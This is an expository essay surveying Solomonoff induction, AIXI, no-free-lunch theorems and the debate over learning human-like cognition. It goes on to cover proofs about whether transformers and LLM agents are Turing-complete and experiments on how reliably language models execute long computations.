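People learn most things without a checker, by seeing examples and guessing how they continue. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for making such guesses. It takes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, gives a program of length l the weight 2⁻ˡ, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote.

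Suppose the data are 0101010101. A 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 35-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s. The first program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the second, so if these were the only two candidates, the next symbol would be 0 with probability 32,768/32,769. If the next symbol is 1, the first program is ruled out and only the second remains.

Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns any pattern that a program can generate, including random patterns with computable probabilities. If the shortest description of a source of 0s and 1s has K bits, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at each step have an expected total of at most about 0.347 × K, even over an endless sequence. For a description of 1,000 bits, that is about 347. Because the total is finite, the predicted probabilities are almost always very close to the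 true ones from some point on.

No program can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually print the data. For a program that is still running, that is a case of the halting problem. A computer can raise its estimate of the total weight by running more and more programs, but it can never calculate how close the estimate is to the true value.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting in 2000, with an idealised agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment, given what it has done and observed so far. It then compares possible plans by the formula

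value of a plan = sum over all q of 2^(−length of q) × (total reward that the plan would earn in q)

and takes the first action of the best plan. AIXI inherits the problem of Solomonoff's method, so nobody can run it either. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps, but its work at every step of its life grows as t × 2ˡ, the same exponential as in Levin's search.

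A program's length depends on the programming language, as the constant c in |p| + c showed, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that some choices of language make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. For instance, the shortest programs in a language might describe worlds that punish an agent forever if it ever does anything. AIXI then does nothing. A predictor would recover from such a bad start because the data would soon contradict it, but an agent that never acts never learns that there is no punishment.

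### Learning without assumptions

Solomonoff's predictor assumes that shorter programs are more likely. Every learner needs some assumption of this kind, as the *no-free-lunch* theorems show. David Wolpert proved them in 1996 and, with William Macready, extended them to search in 1997.

There are 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign yes or no to each of the eight strings of three bits. Suppose a learner sees a rule's answers for six strings and has to guess the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the missing answers. Averaged over these four rules, any guess gets one of the two answers right, so a careful statistician does no better than a coin flip or a learner that deliberately bets against every pattern.

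The theorems average over all rules as if each were equally likely. Almost all rules on long inputs are patternless, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than its complete list of answers. The rules people encounter are not spread evenly over all the possible ones, so a method can do better than chance on them by doing worse on rules that don't turn up. The theorems therefore don't show that general intelligence is impossible, though they are sometimes taken to.

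The amount of data a learner needs depends on how many programs it considers. Anselm Blumer and colleagues showed in 1987 that about 0.7 × L / ε examples are enough for a learner that considers all programs of at most L bits. Any of these programs that fits all the examples will very probably be wrong on less than a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. For programs of up to a billion bits and an error rate of 1 per cent, this comes to about 70 billion examples. By comparison, developers train language models on trillions of words.

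The amount of data need only grow in proportion to the length of the program, but the number of candidate programs doubles with every added bit. The theorem therefore guarantees that a learner has enough examples without providing a way to find a program that fits them. Finding one is thought to be infeasible for some sources. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that are quick to compute but whose outputs look random to every efficient learner.

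### Whether human-like thinking can be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning to think like a person from data is infeasible. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but criticize AI researchers for inferring from this that someone can build it.

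They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person did in it. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length whose behaviour in new situations is human-like slightly more often than chance would make it. The proof that this is intractable runs roughly as follows:

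1. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The question is which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any in NP.
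3. Give the samples to Ingenia's method as if the inputs were situations and the labels were behaviours.
4. Test the resulting program on new samples. If it beats a coin, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does.
5. So Ingenia could solve every problem in NP efficiently, with the help of random sampling, which almost nobody believes possible.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy identified the mistake in the third step. Ingenia's method has to work only on human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that an efficient program can imitate. A method for learning from people is not guaranteed to work on those samples, so the proof needs a method that learns from every such source. Researchers had already known since the 1980s that no efficient method does this if the usual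 assumptions are right.

Guerzhoy also showed that the same argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have done this since 2012. One could even conclude that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

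Van Rooij had stressed in public that the proof allows only sources that an efficient program can sample from. Guerzhoy answered that this restriction still allows sources unlike anything people do, such as strings of nonsense or the output of a cryptographic function.

The proof might be repaired if human behaviour itself included such cases. People can follow algorithms, so some of the examples might show a person computing a function that no efficient learner can predict. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that learning may be easy if the data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the task may become unnatural, like predicting a coded message without seeing the key. He grants that he has not proved van Rooij and colleagues' claim false, and that someone may find a sound proof, which would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour.

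Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. His objection seems decisive against the proof. Language models are also evidence against the claim itself, because Ingenia needed to do only slightly better than chance, and the models predict what people write much better than that, even in texts they have never seen. Defenders can answer that intractability concerns how the required resources grow with the size of the situation, so success at one size does not refute the claim. But human situations are also limited in size, so on that reading the theorem would not rule out building a system that copes with them.

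In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted doubts about language models into three kinds: that human-level language is not computable, that it is computable but intractable, or that it is tractable but no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. He found that many arguments that seem to be about computability or model design are actually about learning.

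He also argued from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that something so unlikely happened.

Gödel had a similar thought but drew the opposite conclusion. In a 1972 letter to the logician Hao Wang, he predicted a theorem showing that the laws of physics could not have formed a human body within geological time, except by a fluke. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this intuition to modern biology, but he adds that complexity theory is far from letting us calculate whether four billion years is a long or a short time for evolving a brain. So evolution is weaker evidence than Guerzhoy suggests, because it shows only that one very long search, with vast numbers of organisms working in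 parallel, succeeded once.

Children show that a learner with the right starting point can learn to behave like a person from a feasible amount of data. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and a child needs only that and some twenty years of experience to become an adult. Children also see far less text than language models do. Nobody knows how much of evolution's search for that starting point engineers would have to repeat.

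## Whether language models are universal computers

A language model is a program, so a universal machine can run it. It is less obvious whether a language model can be set up to run any program. If it can, a long calculation that a model gets wrong is not beyond its kind of machine, and people should look for the cause of the failure in its prompt, training or memory.

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the tokens in their context window through a fixed number of layers and give a score to every token that could come next. In each layer, a step called attention draws information from earlier tokens, with more weight on those that score as relevant. Because a single pass always ends after the last layer, it can't imitate a machine that may run for any number of steps. Software lets the computation continue by adding the chosen token to the end of the text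 and running the network again.

### Text as a tape

INVERT, the machine that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, shows how this loop can do the work of a tape. Suppose that each token carries a tape symbol and the name of a state, and that the window holds the last four tokens. Suppose also that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so that the same window always leads to the same result. The network then has to follow only one rule:

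next token = δ(state in the newest token, symbol in the oldest token)

Here δ is INVERT's own table, without the directions, because INVERT always moves right. The run on 110, followed by a blank, goes like this:

| Tokens produced | Window, oldest to newest | State in newest token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `1 1 0 _` | Q0 | 0, Q0 |
| 1 | `1 0 _ 0` | Q0 | 0, Q0 |
| 2 | `0 _ 0 0` | Q0 | 1, Q0 |
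| 3 | `_ 0 0 1` | Q0 | blank, Q1 |
| 4 | `0 0 1 _` | Q1 | none (halted) |

The window ends up holding 001, INVERT's output. The original 110 is still at the start of the text, but outside the window. In effect, the tape has become a loop in which each symbol drops out at one end while its replacement joins at the other. Computer scientists call such a device a Post machine, after the logician Emil Post. To imitate a move to the left, a Post machine copies symbols around the loop until the earlier cell returns to the front. This takes longer, but Post machines can compute everything that Turing machines can.

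### Proofs in which something grows

In 2021 Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that transformers are Turing-complete. In their construction, each new token records one move of a Turing machine, and the network uses the whole record to work out which cell the machine has reached and what it last wrote there. Longer runs need more digits to represent positions, and their proof allows unlimited digits. In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal reduced this to a number of digits that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. They also showed that such a model can solve every problem in P if it may write polynomially many tokens before it answers. Both proofs assume a window that covers the whole text, however long it becomes.

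*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) showed that a single transformer can compute every computable function if only the prompt changes, just as U needs only a different description on its tape. It notes that real models have limited context windows and that training might never produce the network in the proof. Papers that cite such proofs tend to leave out such caveats. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) infers from the 2021 proof that there is "no fundamental reason" why transformers could not keep track of state correctly, but that proof assumes a network that stores numbers with unlimited digits, and real networks round their numbers.

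Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, avoid numbers of growing bit-size with a single-layer network that simulates a Post machine. They mark positions by adding 2 to the oldest token in the window, 1 to the newest and 0 to the rest. Attention finds the token marked 2 and copies its symbol, and the rest of the layer looks up δ. A longer tape requires a longer window, with the 2 moved further back, but the weights stay the same.

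Li and Wang also worked out how long the window must be. For any s at least as large as the input length, fixed-size transformers with windows proportional to s can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines can solve using a number of cells proportional to s. Earlier proofs needed a window as long as the whole run. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables takes far too long, but a short window is enough because it needs room only for the formula and the current assignment. Simulating each move of the Turing machine may take about as many tokens as the window holds, so a run of a million moves on a thousand cells could need about a billion tokens.

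All these proofs use *hardmax* attention, which draws only on the highest-scoring token. Real networks use *softmax*, which gives every token some weight, so in a long text many unimportant tokens can dilute the weight on an important one. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax. It uses a transformer to simulate a counter machine, which avoids the need to find one particular cell. A counter machine has a few counters, each holding a whole number that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 implies that such machines can do whatever Turing machines can.

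Softmax attention is good at counting, and the text can record every change to a counter. For example, suppose the task is to accept a string if it contains an even number of *a*s. The network writes a token t whenever

(number of *a*s) − 2 × (number of *t*s so far)

is above zero, and accepts when this equals zero. With four *a*s the value goes 4, 2, 0 and the network accepts. With three it goes 3, 1, −1, no rule applies, and the run ends without acceptance.

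Jiang and colleagues prove that their counting networks cannot recognise palindromes, because counting alone loses too much information about order. They add a fixed table, the same for every Turing machine, that specifies which earlier positions the network counts from each position in the text. The network then pads the text with dummy tokens until its length, written in binary, encodes the positions of each letter in turn. For the input *aba*, the letter *a* has the pattern 101. The first length whose binary digits after the leftmost zero are 101 is 21 (10101 in binary), so the network pads the text to 21 tokens. For *b*, with the pattern 010, it continues to 50 tokens and then starts to compute.

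This method is impractical because an input of 100 tokens needs at least 2¹⁰¹ tokens of padding. Jiang and colleagues also multiply the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, to keep attention sharp in long texts. Their construction lets them guarantee, as the hardmax proofs do not, that an idealised learner trained on short inputs will eventually get all longer ones right. They trained small networks on tasks such as recognising binary primes, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and the networks that had the table of positions made no errors on inputs of up to 300.

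### Llama 4 as an interpreter

These proofs construct a network on paper, whereas *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) starts from a commercial model with a fixed context window. It uses a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system applies a finite list of rules to a string of symbols. At each step, it finds the rule for the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

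A system whose rules match only two symbols can still move a marker, which stands for the position of a Turing machine's head. The rule is to copy the first symbol to the end, and to give the copy the marker if the *second* symbol has it. With an asterisk as the marker, three steps go like this:

| Step | String |
|---|---|
| 0 | `a b c* d` |
| 1 | `b c* d a` |
| 2 | `c* d a b*` |
| 3 | `d a b* c` |

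The marker has moved one place left, from c to b. Moving it right is much harder, because each symbol is rewritten using only itself and its right-hand neighbour, so it cannot pick up a marker from its left. To move it right, Schuurmans and colleagues send the marker left all the way round the loop and use other markers to signal when it has arrived. For a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n steps and an ordinary right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. INVERT's four moves on 110 take 248 steps in this construction.

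Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, built a Lag system of this kind from the universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. It has 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, each of which combines a tape symbol, a state (or none) and a marker (or none). They then had Llama 4, a model whose weights Meta has published, carry out the rules:

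1. The software sends the model a prompt that contains all 1,857 rules, followed by the first two symbols of the string. Each symbol is a pair of tokens.
2. The model answers with one symbol, or with two for 14 of the rules, and then a stop marker.
3. The software adds the answer to the end of the string and moves the two-symbol window along by one.
4. The cycle repeats until the universal machine halts.

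Lewandowski and colleagues found the prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong to improve the next version. With the final prompt, Llama 4 gave the right answer for all 1,857 pairs. This check amounts to a proof because the model's answer depends only on the prompt and the two symbols, so a model that is right on every pair is right at every step of every run. The proof requires the model to give the same answer each time, so they set the randomness to zero. They had earlier found such a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google withdrew that model, so nobody could check the result any longer.

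The result is sound, but at each step Llama 4 only has to find one line in a list and copy out the answer. Schuurmans and colleagues had already proved that a 4-gram model can do the same job if the software lets it add two symbols in one step. Universality therefore does not distinguish Llama 4 from a 4-gram model, which is just a table of which symbol follows each run of three.

It is also inefficient. In the 2024 construction, a single right move on a string of 1,000 symbols takes nearly a billion steps, and each step would be a separate request to the model with the entire rule list in the prompt.

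### Networks that nobody has trained

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. They froze each network and trained two small networks around it, an encoder that turns the Lag system's symbols into numbers and a decoder that turns numbers back into symbols. The training adjusted the encoder and decoder to make the frozen network's responses match all 1,857 rules. They tried three designs (attention, recurrent, and a network that updates itself as it reads), each with 30 random starting points. Once the networks used 64 numbers per symbol, every run succeeded within 20,000 rounds of training, and some needed only about 1,000.

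They conclude from this that training gives a language model "programmability", meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that makes the model do what they want, but doesn't give it its computing power. People can program Llama 4 in English, but to program the random network they need a code that only another network could find.

This is right about what the systems can compute, but it understates the contribution of training. The random network could in principle do anything Llama 4 does if its string started with a program for running neural networks, followed by all of Llama 4's weights. In the formula |p| + c, training has moved an enormous c from the prompt into the network, so a ten-word question is enough. "Ease of programming" therefore covers everything the model has learned about medicine, law or French.

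Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that reported failures at planning, logic and mathematics can't show an inherent computational limit, since some prompt would have worked. That is true of the system they studied, in which the string can grow forever and the window eventually passes over all of it. But the failures came from models with ordinary prompts and software, which usually drops or summarizes the oldest part of a text that outgrows the window.

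### One system or a family of systems

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that the literature has confused two questions. The first is what a *fixed system* can do with inputs of every length. Such a system is one trained transformer with one way of choosing the next token and one method of context management, the rules that decide which text goes into the window at each step. The second is what a *family* of transformers can do if it can use a larger transformer for longer inputs. A Turing machine uses the same table of rules for every input, so only a fixed system can be Turing-complete in the usual sense.

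They compare the families to electronic circuits. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a program solves a problem in a given time, then for each input length there is a circuit of limited size that solves it. Nobody concludes from this that a single circuit is universal. If people may choose each circuit freely, a family can even do what no program can. For each n, a trivial circuit prints the nth Busy Beaver number, although no program computes them all.

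By this standard Cui and colleagues reject most earlier claims, including those of Pérez and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal. They also reject Li and Wang's, because the window grows. This last case looks less clear than the others, because Li and Wang change only the length of the window and the position of one mark, by an explicit formula, which is much like adding a disk to a computer. Answers can't be built into their family of models as they can into freely chosen circuits. But nobody runs such a model, since developers fix the window when they build one.

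If the transformer is fixed, what the whole system can compute depends on context management. Cui and colleagues compare simple methods, all with a fixed window and fixed precision:

| What happens to the text | Memory | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model summarises old text, and the summary replaces it | Constant | No more than a machine with a fixed number of states |
| The window moves along from the front, and one token joins the end at each step | Proportional to the input | Whatever a Turing machine can do in that much memory |
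| The same, but some steps add two tokens | Unlimited | Universal |
| The model reads and writes an outside memory | Unlimited | Universal |

Summarising earlier text does not give a system unlimited memory, because the summary has to fit in the window. Suppose a system reads a string of any length, then a second one, and has to decide whether they are equal. The window has only finitely many possible contents, so some two different first strings, x and y, must leave it with the same contents. The system then gives the same answer to "x, x" as to "y, x", and one answer is wrong. The limit is far off in practice, since a window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different contents.

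The two sliding-window methods differ only in whether the text can grow. In the one-token version, each step removes a symbol from the front of the working string and adds one at the back, so the string never gets longer than the input. This makes the system equivalent to a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that may not leave the cells its input occupies. Such a machine can compare two strings of any length. But its memory is limited for each input, so, as with any real computer, a program can determine whether it will halt, which no program can do for a universal machine.

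In the two-token version, when the imitated machine runs off the end of its tape, a rule outputs a blank cell followed by a new end marker, which makes the string one symbol longer. Without the 14 rules of this kind, Lewandowski and colleagues' system would be a linear bounded automaton instead of a universal computer. Their title calls universality "intrinsic" to decoding, but the system's universality depends on software that lets the model add two symbols before the window moves on.

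Cui and colleagues point out that the question is trivial if the context manager is unrestricted, because a context manager that can run Python programs for the model makes the system Turing-complete whatever the model does. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex summarise long conversations, but they also let the model write files and run programs, so the limit on summarising does not apply to them as a whole.

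### A transformer that reads the whole text

A model whose window covered everything would not need context management. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no such transformer can be Turing-complete if it uses the same weights and the same way of marking positions for every input and rounds its numbers to a fixed number of decimal places. This holds even if it can write out its reasoning at any length.

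The argument applies to sums such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1. Many transformers mark the distance between two tokens by angles on a circle, and once the network rounds the angles, their pattern repeats after some number of tokens. In a long enough sum, an extra stretch of "+ 1"s therefore adds only tokens that are indistinguishable from many others in the sum. Attention divides each token's weight by the total of all the weights, and with so many copies the total overflows, so the extra tokens change nothing. The network therefore begins its answers to two sums of different lengths with the same token. The same reasoning applies to each later token, so the network gives both sums the same answer.

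Qiao and colleagues treat any total above a fixed size as infinite. With four decimal places, their argument needs a sum containing more than a hundred million copies of the repeated piece. It shows that perfect addition for all lengths is impossible, but not that a model must fail on the sums people give it.

They also considered networks with unlimited precision. If two inputs of length n differ in one token (other than the last), a transformer with L layers gives them scores that differ by at most a constant times

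(ln n)^(L − 1) / n

This shrinks to zero as n grows, though a single changed digit can change the right answer. So if the right token must score higher than every other token by some fixed margin, the network fails on long enough inputs. Even without this margin, Qiao and colleagues show that the probability of a trained network being right on every input is zero, provided that training does not favour any exact setting of the weights and that there are few acceptable ways of writing out the reasoning. It is still unknown whether an infinitely precise transformer could be Turing-complete without such conditions.

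For two layers and a million tokens, the formula gives about 0.000014. For 80 layers, it stays above 1 until the text has about 10²¹² tokens, so it sets no useful limit for a network that deep on any text that could exist.

The theorems do not contradict the earlier proofs. Li and Wang change how positions are marked when the window grows, and Jiang and colleagues multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, while Qiao and colleagues assume that the position marking and the scaling of scores stay fixed. Turing-completeness therefore depends on details that the phrase "transformers are Turing-complete" leaves out.

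Qiao and colleagues then prove that an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools and stored memory, is Turing-complete even if it rounds its numbers. Their agent repeats a short cycle:

1. One transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop.
2. If the work is not finished, a simple tool picks out what the next step needs.
3. A second transformer carries out one move of the Turing machine.
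4. Another tool writes the result into the memory.

The same transformer can fill both roles if the prompt specifies which one. The tools run in linear time and are the same for every Turing machine the agent simulates. The network's size depends on the machine's table but not on the input, so a network built for U's table would run any other program without changes. Each step uses only a short output from the model, and the memory can grow as much as the run requires. In a small arithmetic experiment, such agents also outperformed single models on long expressions.

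Cui et al. and Qiao et al. thus agree that a system's computing power comes largely from what surrounds the network. The same is true of a Turing machine, which has a finite rule table and could not even compare two long strings without its tape.

### How much work an encoding may do

If universality can come from the surroundings, it may come from the encoding too. A program must be able to do the encoding, which rules out codes that simply mark which programs halt, but even a computable code can do much of the computation. In the random networks, for example, the code has about 16,000 adjustable numbers (64 for each of 249 symbols), while the answers to the 1,857 rules come to only about 15,000 bits, so the code had plenty of room to store the rules.

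Mathematicians had a similar argument in 2007 about a very small Turing machine. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the program Mathematica, had conjectured that this machine, with two states and three symbols, is universal:

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 2 | left | A |
| A | 2 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 0 | 2 | left | A |
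| B | 1 | 2 | right | B |
| B | 2 | 0 | right | A |

In May he offered $25,000 for a proof or disproof, and in October his company announced that Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, had won. Smith had shown that the machine can simulate a tag system, a relative of the Lag system that was already known to be universal.

The machine has no halting state, though, and Smith's construction starts it on a tape filled with an endless pattern that never repeats, rather than on a finite input with blanks on either side. Martin Davis, a logician on the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had approved the proof. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that similar techniques would make a linear bounded automaton universal, which is known to be false. Smith answered that someone would have to keep restarting such an automaton by hand, whereas the pattern on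 his tape restarts the machine automatically. He had also shown that the process that generates the pattern is not itself universal. Wolfram's journal *Complex Systems* published the proof in 2020.

Smith's last point answers the worry that the pattern contains a hidden universal computer. But the computation still depends on the pattern, because the machine can't run forever on a finite piece of it. The claim of universality therefore applies to the machine together with an endless supply of prepared tape, which is why some people call the machine only "weakly" universal.

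The code for Llama 4 does much less. It replaces each of the 249 symbols separately with a fixed pair of tokens and never compares two symbols, so it could not carry out any of the rules. The random networks' code also handles symbols one at a time, so the frozen network has to combine each pair. But training chose that code to fit the rules, so the code is the program and the network does little more than mix numbers. Jiang and colleagues need no outside encoder because their transformer does its own encoding, but this takes exponentially many dummy tokens. In Qiao and colleagues' agent, the tools help at every step instead of preparing the input once. They only find, copy and replace text, so they supply a tape and a way of moving along it, while the transformer supplies the rule table.

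## How reliably language models carry out long computations

The proofs that language models can be universal computers depend on the model following its rules correctly at every step, however long the run. Researchers could check this for Llama 4 because the system around it only ever needed 1,857 different answers. Someone who types the rules of an unfamiliar machine into a prompt has no such guarantee and can only try it and see how far the model gets before its first mistake.

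### Language models in the role of U

Lima and colleagues did this with 116 randomly generated Turing machines, written in the notation shown earlier for INVERT. The machines have two, four or eight states, start with 8 to 64 symbols on the tape, and halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 moves. The prompt breaks each move into seven small steps that follow U's cycle. The model explains each step and writes out the new tape. Ordinary software then compares the tape with the correct one and either prompts the model for the next move or, at the first mistake, ends the run.

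They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model attempted every machine twice, once with the whole conversation so far in its window and once with only the instructions, the rules and the current tape. That makes 928 runs. The measure of success was

accuracy at step i = (runs whose first i moves were all correct) / (runs of machines that make at least i moves)

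This is the share of runs still free of error at step i, though Lima and colleagues mistakenly describe it in their introduction as the chance of getting move i right.

Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25 per cent from 60 moves onwards. Only 44 of the machines run that long, so Gemini 2.5 Pro got through 60 moves on at most ten of them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 finished a machine that needs 128 moves, and only when they could see the whole conversation.

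The runs with a trimmed conversation generally did worse. This is surprising, because trimming makes every move a short, fresh problem. Lima and colleagues suspect that the earlier moves in the conversation help the model work out the next one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's 116 runs with the whole conversation cost $199, while an ordinary Python program in the same software package carries out the same seven steps for almost nothing.

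The best of the four models dates from June 2025 and the newest from April 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which may get much further.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability p, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of n correct moves in a row is then pⁿ. With p = 0.977 and n = 60,

0.977⁶⁰ ≈ 0.25

A model that is right on 97.7 per cent of single moves roughly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's record at step 60. A model that got only a quarter of its moves right would hardly ever reach the fourth move. A model needs to be right 99.93 per cent of the time to have an even chance of finishing a thousand moves, and 99.99993 per cent of the time to have an even chance of finishing a million.

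Mistakes may not be independent, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits badly and proposed another. At each step of a long calculation, the network should attend to only a few tokens, but it gives the irrelevant ones a little weight too. In their account, these small errors build up with the length of the task. The output stays exactly right until the total crosses some threshold, when a wrong token outscores the right one.

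Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the network can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with the one for independent mistakes, after setting both to 25 per cent at 60 steps.

| Steps | Independent mistakes | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
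| 10 | 79% | 100% |
| 20 | 63% | 92% |
| 40 | 40% | 48% |
| 60 | 25% | 25% |
| 128 | 5% | 6% |

The right-hand column looks more like what Lima and colleagues describe, a sharp drop after about 20 moves. But they did not fit either curve to their data, and they asked for one move at a time, whereas Raju and Netrapalli asked for a whole answer at once.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list or adding binary numbers. It fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified a single method, the formula fitted the results.

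The formula's good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, since a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. A further experiment by Raju and Netrapalli is more persuasive. If the errors come from difficulty finding the right token among many similar ones, labels should help. They had the smaller model, Flash, multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that each digit is labelled with its place (the hundreds digit comes with x²). Flash did better with these labels than Pro did without them.

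### Tag systems

The error rate also depends heavily on the task. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had models run tag systems, relatives of the Lag system that Llama 4 carried out. At each step, a tag system reads the first symbol of a string, adds the text that its rule gives to the end, and deletes the first m symbols. With m = 2 and the rules A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D, a run begins like this:

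| Step | String | Symbol read | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `B A E E C` | B | D |
| 1 | `E E C D` | E | D |
| 2 | `C D D` | C | EEEDD |
| 3 | `D E E E D D` | D | BC |

Tag systems of this kind are Turing-complete when m is at least 2. Wu and colleagues generated 100 of them at random, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 94 without a mistake for 30 steps or until the system halted. This implies an accuracy of about 99.8 per cent per step, with roughly a tenth of the error rate implied by the model's results on Lima and colleagues' machines. The tag systems' strings start with at most nine symbols, so the model has less to copy. Its accuracy declined steadily as m rose above 10 and was close to zero beyond 15.

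Wu and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro run ten systems for up to 1,000 steps. It made its first mistake at step 16 in the worst run and at step 683 in the best. They conclude that a model that produces text one token at a time inevitably fails as the number of steps grows. Ten runs with one model cannot establish this, and eventual failure matters little if the error rate can be made small enough.

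Wu and colleagues also compared this skill with performance on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and found a correlation of 0.88 across twelve models. Some correlation was to be expected, because larger models tend to be better at everything. The twelve also exclude two models from the same paper that clearly don't fit the pattern. OpenAI's o3-mini ran only 7 of the 100 tag systems but solved 87 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3 ran 82 and solved 52 per cent. The researchers capped most outputs at 16,384 tokens, so models that reason at length before they answer may have reached the limit before finishing.

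### Training a model to keep its place

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, tried to lower the error rate by training. They wrote Python programs for 18 tasks, had each program print a record of its own run, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these records. They modelled the records on a Turing machine. Each record lists every step in order, and each step is small and begins by copying out the data it needs, so the model doesn't have to look far back in the text.

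The model was trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones. On the longest sums it got 86.5 per cent right, compared with 35 and 24 per cent for models trained by two earlier methods. All the features of the records mattered. In one task, accuracy on the longest inputs fell from 62 per cent with the full method to 11 per cent when the records could skip steps.

Training on one task barely improved performance on the others, even those that use the same kind of algorithm. So each round of training produces something like INVERT, a machine for one job, whereas Lima and colleagues' experiment requires a universal machine. Somebody also has to write a program for the task before training can begin, and a laptop could run that program instead. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, already solved their tasks well.

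### Apple's puzzles

The best-known results on long computations come from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning on puzzles of adjustable size to avoid problems that models may have met in training. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The others were a game of jumping checkers, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

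Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times at each size on models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On every puzzle, accuracy fell as the size grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but its accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models' reasoning grew longer with puzzle size at first but became shorter near the point of collapse, although most models were well below their length limit.

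Giving the models the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this especially telling, because finding a method should be harder than following one. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

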